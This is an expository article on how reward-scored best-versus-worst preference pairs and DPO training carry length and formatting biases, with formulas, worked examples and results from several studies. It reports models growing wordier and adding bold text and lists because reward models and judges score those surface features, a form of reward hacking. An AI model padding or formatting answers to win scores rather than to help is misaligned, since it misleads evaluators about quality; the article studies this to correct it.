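# Length and style biases in preference pairs built from reward-scored responses

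## How scored answers become preference pairs

Preference training follows two earlier stages, in which a language model learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing and then to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. In preference training, a label marks one of two answers to the same prompt as better, and training shifts the model towards that answer. In the classical version, people supply the labels. Human labels are expensive, so many developers now sample several answers from the model in training, score them with a second model, called a reward model, and pair the highest-scored answer with the lowest.

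Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in length or formatting as well as quality. If the reward model scores answers higher just for being longer or more heavily formatted, the preference pairs will have the same bias, and the trained model may end up writing longer and more heavily formatted answers that are no better. Verbosity drift here means growth in answer length that better content does not explain, and format bias means a preference for surface features such as lists, bold text or emojis when the content is the same.

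Many of the central experiments date from 2024, but the method is still in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes pairs built from the highest- and lowest-scored of four answers. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes preference pairs for writing tasks, built from sampled answers scored by an in-house reward model.

### What a reward model is

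A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is used as a proxy for human approval. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, built theirs in the usual way. They took an instruction-tuned language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single score. They then trained the model on comparisons, because human raters find it easier to choose between two answers than to give one an absolute score.

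Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50% that a rater prefers the first answer. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

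$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the comparisons, where y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l the other.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every answer's score for a prompt changes nothing. A score of 3.0 therefore means little by itself and can't be compared with a 3.0 on another prompt. This loss also falls whenever the score picks up anything that predicts the rater's choice, whether or not it is a good reason for the choice. If raters picked the longer answer somewhat more often than its content deserved, a score that rises with length fits the data better than one that does not. Dong and colleagues found a bias towards length in both reward models they checked.

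Reward models also make plain mistakes. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the model that Dong and colleagues trained was right on 99.4% of the ordinary chat comparisons but only 65.1% of the hard ones. So a small difference in score is weak evidence that one answer is better.

The following group of five answers to one prompt is invented, and it serves as the running example for the cases to come.

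| Answer | Length (characters) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 2.0 |
| B | 1,400 | 2.9 |
| C | 1,700 | 2.6 |
| D | 2,100 | 3.0 |
| E | 2,600 | 3.1 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, E's 1.1-point lead over A means a rater would prefer E 75% of the time. E's 0.2-point lead over B lowers that to only 55%, and E is nearly twice as long as B.

### From a scored group to a pair

In the pipeline that Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, the developer samples n answers to each prompt from the model, often five, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scored answer becomes the chosen half of the pair and the lowest-scored becomes the rejected half, which they call conventional practice. The developer discards the other answers. Repeating this over tens of thousands of prompts yields a dataset without any new human labels.

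In the example group, best-versus-worst selection makes E the chosen answer and A the rejected one. The length gap (the chosen answer's length minus the rejected answer's) is 1,500 characters. If the developer had chosen B instead of E, the gap would have been 300 characters, and the score difference would have fallen only from 1.1 to 0.9.

Developers vary the details. One experiment in *BEACON* (2025), a paper on when to stop sampling, used groups of 16 answers and dropped a prompt if all 16 scored the same. The LLM-jp developers prompted a general language model, gpt-oss-120b, to grade each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, rather than using a purpose-built reward model. They kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and the worst at least two points lower. To limit length bias, they also discarded pairs in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens (words or fragments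 of words) as the other. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) similarly removes pairs whose answers differ in length by more than 100 words. E is about 2.4 times as long as A, so the pair E over A would very probably exceed both length limits. Neither rule replaces a discarded pair with a better-matched one from the same group, such as B over A.

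Xiao and colleagues tested the conventional pairing on four models, with groups of 5 to 200 answers, and found that larger groups did not bring steady gains, even though the best of 200 answers should beat the best of five. One model's results fluctuated, and the others' eventually fell. The researchers then sampled 200 answers per prompt and picked out seven positions in the spread of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. Results were best when the rejected answer scored near two standard deviations below the mean, rather than at the minimum. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two below gave 48.18% on a length-corrected measure explained below, about three percentage points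 more than the conventional pairing. Results were worse than with the conventional pairing when the two scores were close together. A chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one just one above it gave 34.63%.

A wide difference in score helps, but pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses from a large group does not produce the best model. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because those pairs gave the lowest training loss. The experiment did not isolate length, but it does show that the choice of pair matters even when the scores stay the same.

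### What DPO does with the pair

The pairs then go into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a replacement for reinforcement learning. The older procedure looks for a model that earns high reward without straying far from where it started. Two models appear in the mathematics: the policy π, which is the model in training, and the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy, usually of the fine-tuned model at the outset. A constant β sets how much straying costs. For any reward r, the ideal policy under this trade-off multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning that relation around expresses the reward through the policy:

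$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer, but it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

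Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if the policy gives the answer more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less. The loss falls as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's.

The gradient of the loss, which sets the direction of each training step, has two parts. One raises the probability of the chosen answer and the other lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Both are multiplied by the same weight, which is large when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward and small when the chosen answer's is much higher. At the first step, the policy and reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight (leaving out β) is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of E by 5 and lowered that of A by 5. The implicit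 rewards are then 1 point apart, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, and the weight has fallen to 0.27.

The reward model's scores are used to choose the pair, but they don't appear in the loss. E's 1.1-point lead over A is therefore treated the same as a 0.1-point lead would be. The loss also doesn't identify which of the many differences between E and A earned the higher score. Correctness, tone, the extra 1,500 characters and any bullet points all share one label, and the training step strengthens whatever sets E apart from A.

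The loss also doesn't determine how the gap widens. If the log-probability of E *falls* by 10 while that of A falls by 20, the implicit rewards are again 1 point apart and the loss is again 0.31. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They show by theory and experiment that it tends to be stronger the more similarly the model represents the two answers internally. When both answers lose probability, other answers gain it. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach refusal of unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

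Later work confirms the pattern. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell in a small model, Pythia-410M, even as the separation between them improved. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. A DPO-trained model does not simply copy the chosen answers, and its own answers may fall outside the range of lengths in the data.

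### Repeating the loop

In iterative DPO, the trained model generates the next batch of answers. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. After each round, they sampled answers from the newest model, ranked them with the same reward model, and trained again on the best and worst. Each round started from the previous round's model, but the reference model in the loss remained the original fine-tuned model.

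This method is appealing because the pairs can be updated as the model improves, whereas a dataset collected beforehand provides little information about answers that only the improved model would give. The reward model can be updated too. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model label new answers in every round and retrained their reward model on the labels. Their model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third.

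A fixed reward model that favors long answers can make responses longer over repeated rounds. If the first round makes long answers like E more common, the second round samples a group of answers that are longer overall, then picks the best and worst from that group. In mathematics, an outside check on whether the result is right gives some protection, but open-ended questions have no such check.

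### How to tell whether a longer answer is a better one

Most of the experiments below report results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and returns the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. A model that matched the baseline would score 50%.

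The judge also prefers longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. A developer therefore cannot tell from the raw win rate alone whether a model has improved or become wordier, and one who trains on length-biased pairs may mistake longer answers for progress.

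Their remedy is to fit a statistical model of the judge's choices. It predicts the probability of a win from the sum of three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left( \text{model} + \phi \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right) + \text{instruction} \right)$$

The model term captures how the tested model compares with the baseline overall, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term compares the lengths of the two answers to each instruction. Because tanh flattens out, extra length adds little once an answer is already much longer than the other. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each tested model, measures how strongly length affected the judge's preferences. After fitting, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions.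 The result is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the tested model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer together than before. The ranking of models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model trained with DPO on reward-scored pairs, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, which put it below Claude 3 Opus.

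The measure is still in use. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports the raw rate, the length-controlled rate and the average length together, which is the most informative way to report. For ordinary DPO, the figures are 39.49%, 41.84% and 1,909 characters on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 70.40%, 66.90% and 1,900 characters on Gemma-2-9B-it. The correction raised the Llama model's rate and lowered the Gemma model's, although their answers were about equally long, so average length does not determine the direction of the correction.

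The length-controlled win rate corrects for length but not directly for format. Dubois and colleagues note that language-model judges are also known to be biased by the presence of lists and that the fit could include a term for it, but the standard measure does not. Where lists make an answer longer, the length term may absorb part of their effect. Any remaining advantage from layout counts as quality, so a model that learned to put everything in bold bullet points could raise its length-controlled win rate without giving better answers.

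Chosen and rejected answers can differ in format even when they are equally long. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines unscored pairs in which a stronger model writes every chosen answer and a weaker one writes every rejected answer. In one such set, the chosen and rejected answers were almost equally long. A simple classifier that used only features such as bold text and hash signs still told them apart in the two sets tested, scoring 83% and 100%, where guessing would score 50%. These pairs come from two models with different styles, whereas a scored group usually comes from one model, so format probably separates scored answers less clearly.

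### Where length can enter

If a model writes longer answers after this process, there are three possible causes. One is the scores. In the example group, a reward model that added about 0.17 points for every 1,000 extra characters, regardless of content, would account for E's whole lead over B.

Pair selection may also contribute to the length bias. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses in a group can turn a slight length bias in the scores into a gap of 1,500 characters, even when another available pair differs by only 300. The loss may also lengthen answers more than the pairs justify, which is why *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) adds a length term to it.

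The extra length may come from the scores, the choice of pair or the loss. Each cause suggests a different fix, and fixing the wrong one could leave the drift unchanged or make the model somewhat worse. In the cases, we therefore ask how much of the extra length comes from each.

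## Best and worst of eight answers: how a weak length preference becomes a large length gap

A reward model with a weak preference for long answers can still produce pairs with a large length gap, because best-versus-worst selection pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group. The gap depends on how strongly score and length correlate among answers to the same prompt. RLHF Workflow (Dong et al., 2024) measured this correlation.

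### Three rounds of best and worst

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on public instruction data. In each of the three rounds, the current model wrote eight answers to every prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. A lower temperature keeps a model closer to its most likely wording. The best and worst answers formed the preference pair unless they were identical.

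Dong and colleagues chose the best and worst of eight answers because, in their theory, the model learns most from comparing answers that differ a lot, and these two usually differ more than two answers drawn at random. Their main measure, the length-controlled win rate, rose from 10.2% for the fine-tuned model to 31.3% after the three rounds, while ordinary DPO on data collected beforehand reached 22.5%. But the answers became much longer than the fine-tuned model's, and Dong and colleagues suspected that the reward model was the cause.

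### Score and length within one group

To check, they took 2,000 prompts, sampled several answers to each from the fine-tuned model, and computed the correlation between score and length for each prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that score rises with length in a perfectly straight line, and 0 that the two have no linear relation. The average was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an openly available reward model, and 0.06 for the reward model they trained themselves. They attribute part of the difference to three datasets in their training mix (Capybara, OpenOrca and UltraInteract), in which the preferred answers are shorter than the rejected ones.

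Dong and colleagues give the number of answers per prompt as 8 in the text but 16 in the figure caption. In describing training, they also set the group size at 8 but count 16 answers per prompt in the total. This discrepancy hardly affects the average correlations, but it does affect the length gap to expect from those correlations.

Both correlations are small. A correlation of 0.19 means that length accounts for less than 4% of the variation in score within a group. By comparison, the correlation in the invented group of answers A to E is 0.80.

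### From a correlation to a length gap

Suppose that score and length are jointly normal within a group. Each then follows a bell curve, and the expected length changes in a straight line with the score. Let c be their correlation, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of length for the prompt. If z is an answer's score, measured in standard deviations from the group's mean score, then its length is

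$$\text{length} = \mu + \sigma\left(c\,z + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\varepsilon\right)$$

where ε is random variation in length that has nothing to do with the score. Best-versus-worst selection uses only z, so ε averages zero in the chosen answers and in the rejected ones. The chosen answer's expected length is therefore μ plus cσ times the expected highest z, and the rejected answer's is μ plus cσ times the expected lowest z. Subtracting one from the other gives

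$$E[\text{length gap}] = c\,\sigma\,d_n$$

where d_n is the expected range, highest minus lowest, of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The last two columns below give the expected length gap in standard deviations of length.

| Answers in the group (n) | Expected range (d_n) | Gap at c = 0.06 | Gap at c = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
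| 16 | 3.53 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 5.49 | 0.33 | 1.04 |

If the answers to a typical prompt have a standard deviation of 500 characters, groups of eight would give an average length gap of about 270 characters with UltraRM-13B and 85 with Dong and colleagues' own reward model. Moving from two answers to eight multiplies the gap by 2.5. At a correlation of 0.19, it also raises the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer from 56% to 65%. The gap grows more slowly as answers are added, so going from 8 to 200 does not quite double it.

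The same multiplication applies to anything that correlates with the score, including real quality, so larger groups widen the length and quality gaps by the same factor in this model. With 20,000 pairs in a round, a length shift of half a standard deviation is easily large enough for the language model to pick up, even though a third of the chosen answers are shorter than their rejected partners.

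The calculation ignores several factors. Answer lengths are usually skewed, with a few very long answers, and Dong and colleagues capped theirs at 2,048 tokens. The score may rise with length up to a point and then level off, which would shrink the gap at the extremes. Correlations also vary between prompts. The average gap will be larger than the formula gives if they are highest where answers vary most in length, and smaller if they are lowest there. The measurement comes from the fine-tuned model before any preference training, and the correlation may change in later rounds.

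Not all of the correlation is bias, since a longer answer sometimes scores higher because it covers something the shorter one missed. A correlation of 0.19 therefore gives an estimate of the length gap in the pairs, but not of how much of that gap is due to bias.

Dong and colleagues repeated the training with UltraRM-13B and, as one would expect, got a model that wrote longer answers. On the Chat-Arena-Hard benchmark, its answers were about 14% longer than those of the model trained with their own reward model. The two reward models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length bias. Dong and colleagues also tried subtracting a length penalty from the scores to shorten their own model's answers.

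### Earlier evidence that reward gains came from length

A year earlier, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had found much stronger correlations. It studied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning method that DPO was meant to replace. In PPO, the reward model scores the policy's answers during training, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The study used 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings: WebGPT (general questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated labels).

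PPO raised both the scores and the lengths of answers. To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average scores within each bucket. If training had only made answers longer, more of them would fall into higher-scoring buckets, but the average score within each bucket would stay the same. The average rise within buckets, weighted by the number of answers in each, is therefore the part of the gain that length does not explain.

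| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate of PPO over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The exact figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. In a second run, with a stronger penalty that kept the policy closer to its starting point, 15.1% of the gain was not explained by length. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already near the length limit and could not get much longer.

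The bottom row of the table comes from a more drastic test, in which Singhal and colleagues removed the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, set above the starting average. According to a panel of language models, the resulting model did about as well against the starting model as ordinary PPO had. The judges' possible preference for longer answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of 48%, although those answers averaged 141 tokens and the length-rewarded model's only 118. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the starting model kept the length-rewarded model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description to reach the target.

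They also measured the correlation between score and length over eight answers to the same prompt, as Dong and colleagues later did. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Pairing the best and worst answers using reward models like these would give expected length gaps of 1.6 to 2.1 standard deviations. A reward model they trained to prefer harmless answers had a correlation of about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is often the safest reply. With that model, the chosen answers would tend to be shorter than the rejected ones.

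The preference data favored longer answers much less strongly. The longer answer won in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most comparisons and relied mainly on length for their confident predictions, whether right or wrong. A slight preference for length in the labels can therefore become a strong one in the scores before anyone selects a pair. When they balanced the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between length and score fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but only to 0.62 on RLCD, and the reward models became less accurate in all three settings.

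Training with DPO directly on the same preference data also lengthened answers, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. The increase was smaller than with PPO in every setting.

### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved since then, but their scores still correlate with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between score and length for four current reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. These figures pool answers to many different prompts, so they can't be used directly in the formula. A reward model with no preference for length among answers to the same question could still show a positive correlation if it gives high scores to programming answers and those answers tend to be long.

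The size of the gap also depends on how much answers to the same prompt vary in length. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built best-versus-worst pairs from difficult synthetic prompts, scoring the answers with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The answers in their dataset average about 5,300 characters.

Suppose answers of that length had a standard deviation of 500 characters within each prompt, and length had a correlation of 0.3 with the score. The expected gap for groups of five would be about 350 characters, or roughly 7% of an average answer. A fairly strong correlation may therefore produce only a modest percentage gap if the answers in each group are about equally long.

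### Which answers to pair

The formula also suggests that choosing a less extreme pair should reduce the length gap without changing the scores, since the expected gap is c times σ times the distance between the two scores in standard deviations. But the quality gap would shrink too, leaving less of what the model was meant to learn.

Xiao and colleagues tested conventional pairing with larger groups. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 46.9% with groups of 20 answers to 42.0% with groups of 400. They then kept the highest-scored of 400 answers as the chosen answer and varied the rejected one. The score distances in the table are estimates from the normal model.

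| Rejected answer | Distance between scores (standard deviations) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored | 5.9 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 5.0 | 49.1% | 50.2% |
| One below the mean | 4.0 | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| At the mean | 3.0 | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| One above the mean | 2.0 | 42.3% | 38.4% |
| Two above the mean | 1.0 | 28.4% | 27.8% |

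Rejecting an average answer instead of the worst one halves the distance and should halve the length gap, yet the model scored about six points higher. Below a distance of three, performance fell quickly. Xiao and colleagues report win rates rather than answer lengths, so the effect on length is an inference. The length-controlled rate also still depends partly on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that one model's rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to write changed, so the small differences among the middle rows mean little.

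Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the highest-scored of all the answers with the lowest-scored of five picked at random. With 400 answers, the expected gap between the two scores is then about 4.1 standard deviations, compared with 5.9 for the highest and lowest of all 400.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, likewise found that the rejected answer matters less than the chosen one. They collected five answers per prompt from several sources, ranked them with a Skywork reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, pairing the best answer with the worst gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.5%. Pairing the best with the second best still gave 33.6%, although the average score difference fell from 7.6 points to 2.3. Changing the chosen answer lowered the win rate more. With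 the worst answer still as the rejected one, the rate fell to 30.9% when the second best was chosen and 25.8% when the second worst was.

A developer worried about length could therefore pair the best answer with a better rejected answer than usual, and lose perhaps three points. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments by Khaki and colleagues (2024), in which pairing the best answer with another chosen at random from the group worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. In a group of eight, the formula gives the random pairing a length gap 43% smaller than that of the best and worst. Neither comparison shows how much of the best answer's advantage comes from quality, because in both studies a reward model decided which answer was best.

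Pan and colleagues' theory explains why the rejected answer still matters for length. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

An answer gains probability according to how much more common it is among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If β is 0.1, the ratio of the two frequencies is raised to the power of 10 at the optimum, so an answer that is 20% more common among the chosen has its weight multiplied by about 6. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, and the chosen and rejected answers in a best-versus-worst pair are not independent. Still, long chosen answers do not push the policy towards length if the rejected answers are equally long.

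Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, build this idea into the selection. For every possible pair in a group of five answers, they divide the score difference, after a logistic transformation, by a measure of how much the two answers differ overall. That measure is the edit distance (the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other) plus the difference in the answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. They select the pair with the highest ratio, so a large score difference counts for less if the two answers have little text in common.

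On answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the average edit distance fell 18%, from 434 tokens with conventional pairing to 356, while the score difference fell 15%. On answers from a Mistral model, the edit distance fell 36% and the score difference only 16%. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored higher after training on either set of new pairs than on the conventional ones. The edit distance is never smaller than the difference in length, so choosing pairs with a low edit distance limits the length gap. But edit distance also counts differences in wording between answers of equal length, and reducing those may have contributed as much to the improvement as reducing the length gap.

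## Lists and bold text: training on pairs from a reward model with a known format bias

Balancing pairs for length does not remove format bias. Format bias is also harder to study, because formatted answers are often also more detailed or better organised. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by changing only the format. They measured the format bias of existing reward models, built a known bias into new ones, and counted how often models trained on the resulting scores used bold text and lists.

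### Pairs that differ only in format

Zhang and colleagues sampled answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from seven open models. For each of six patterns, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs, each with an answer that contained the pattern and a version with the pattern removed. A reward model with no format bias would give the formatted versions a win rate of about 50%, counting each tie as half a win.

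| Model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (as a judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |

With 200 pairs, a result within about seven percentage points of 50% could be due to chance. ArmoRM, which combines scores for several qualities of content, therefore shows no detectable preference for lists but a near-total preference for bold text.

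Dong and colleagues trained the reward model FsfairX. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with length, but it scored the response with bold text higher in 95.5% of pairs. A developer who checked only for length bias would have missed this. Other researchers retrained FsfairX to remove several biases, though not format bias. The resulting model, OffsetBias, has a weaker bias toward bold text than FsfairX but a stronger bias toward lists.

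These win rates measure how consistently a model prefers a format, not how much the format adds to the score. Suppose B is the only answer in the example group with bold text. A bonus of 0.3 points for bold would raise its score from 2.9 to 3.2, so it would be chosen over E, which scores 3.1, but with a bonus of 0.05 points E would still be chosen. Either bonus would produce a 100% win rate on the test pairs if the reward model otherwise gave both answers in each pair the same score.

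### Building a bias into a reward model

To see how much biased data it takes to produce such preferences, Zhang and colleagues took 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, none containing bold text or lists. They trained a baseline reward model on these pairs, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the biased versions, they added a few pairs like those used in the test, always labelling the formatted answer as better.

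Adding 500 such pairs, or 0.7% of the dataset, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5% and the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. With only 100 pairs, the preference for lists was already 71.5%, while that for bold text was just 61%. Increasing the list pairs from 500 to 1,000 added only two points, which is within the margin of error.

Five hundred biased pairs are enough to bias the reward model because only format explains their labels, so the model can lower its loss on them only by learning to score format. The baseline data also contained no pairs in which a formatted answer lost to a plain one. Ordinary preference data does contain such pairs, so adding 500 biased ones would probably have a weaker effect there.

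The baseline model's 57.5% for bold text is just outside the margin of error, although its training pairs contained no bold text. It may have inherited a slight preference from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which uses bold in about half of its answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. Chat models pick up formatting habits in training. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier given only Markdown elements such as bold text, headers and bullet points identified which chat model had written an answer 73.1% of the time. Its accuracy was only 38.5% for base models, which have not had chat training and tend to write plain text.

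### From biased scores to formatted answers

Zhang and colleagues then used four reward models to build preference pairs: the baseline, one biased towards bold text, one biased towards lists, and one biased towards both. They sampled five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each reward model, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. All four trained models used more bold text and more lists than the starting model. Training with the bold-biased reward model led to more bold text than training with the baseline.

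The increase under the baseline is harder to explain, since that reward model showed no preference for lists in the paired test. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of selection in a separate experiment with no training, in which they sampled 256 answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scored one. On the AlpacaEval prompts, bold text appeared in 53.6% of single answers, 60.5% of those selected by the baseline reward model, and 65.8% of those selected by the bold-biased one. More than half of the increase occurred without any injected bias. The share of answers with lists also rose under the baseline, from 67.5% to 69.9%.

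Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing formatted examples from the training data does not fully remove the bias. That is plausible for bold text, given the baseline's slight preference for it. For lists, it seems more likely that Llama-3-8B-Instruct tends to use them in its more detailed or better organised answers. Even a reward model with no format bias would then select more responses with lists, so a rise in formatting after training can't all be attributed to format bias.

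### One large round, three small ones and PPO

The next experiment compared training methods using the reward model biased towards both bold text and lists. It started from Dong and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, which almost never uses bold text. Offline DPO used answers to 60,000 prompts, all sampled from the starting model and scored once. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and, like PPO, used new answers from the model as it changed. The formatting columns show the share of answers to the AlpacaEval prompts that contained each pattern.

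| Model | Bold text | Lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO by Dong and colleagues | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |

After its first round of training on 20,000 pairs, the iterative DPO model already used about as much formatting as the offline DPO model did after 60,000. Its length-controlled win rate was also about the same, at 20.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, beyond a certain point, adding more pairs doesn't increase the bias.

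The mathematics of DPO gives a reason to expect this. All 60,000 offline pairs came from the same starting model and the same reward model, so formatted answers should be about equally common in the first 20,000 pairs and the remaining 40,000. In the formula from Pan and colleagues, the best policy depends on how much more common an answer is among the chosen than among the rejected. Adding pairs makes the estimate of that ratio more precise but does not change the ratio itself. DPO also gives each pair less weight as training separates the chosen answers from the rejected.

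The offline pairs also contained very little bold text. If 0.37% of the starting model's answers contain it, fewer than 2% of groups of five include one such answer, so at most about 1,100 of the 60,000 pairs could differ in bold text. After offline training, the share was 4.2%, and at that level about 19% of groups include one. A second round of pairs from a model at that level would have roughly ten times as many chances per prompt to reward bold text.

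Zhang and colleagues also replaced the reference model after each round, whereas Dong and colleagues kept the original throughout. Replacing it resets the implicit rewards to zero and the weight on each pair to its initial value, so each round can add to the formatting learned in the previous one. Length grew in a similar way in the Storm-7B experiments, discussed later.

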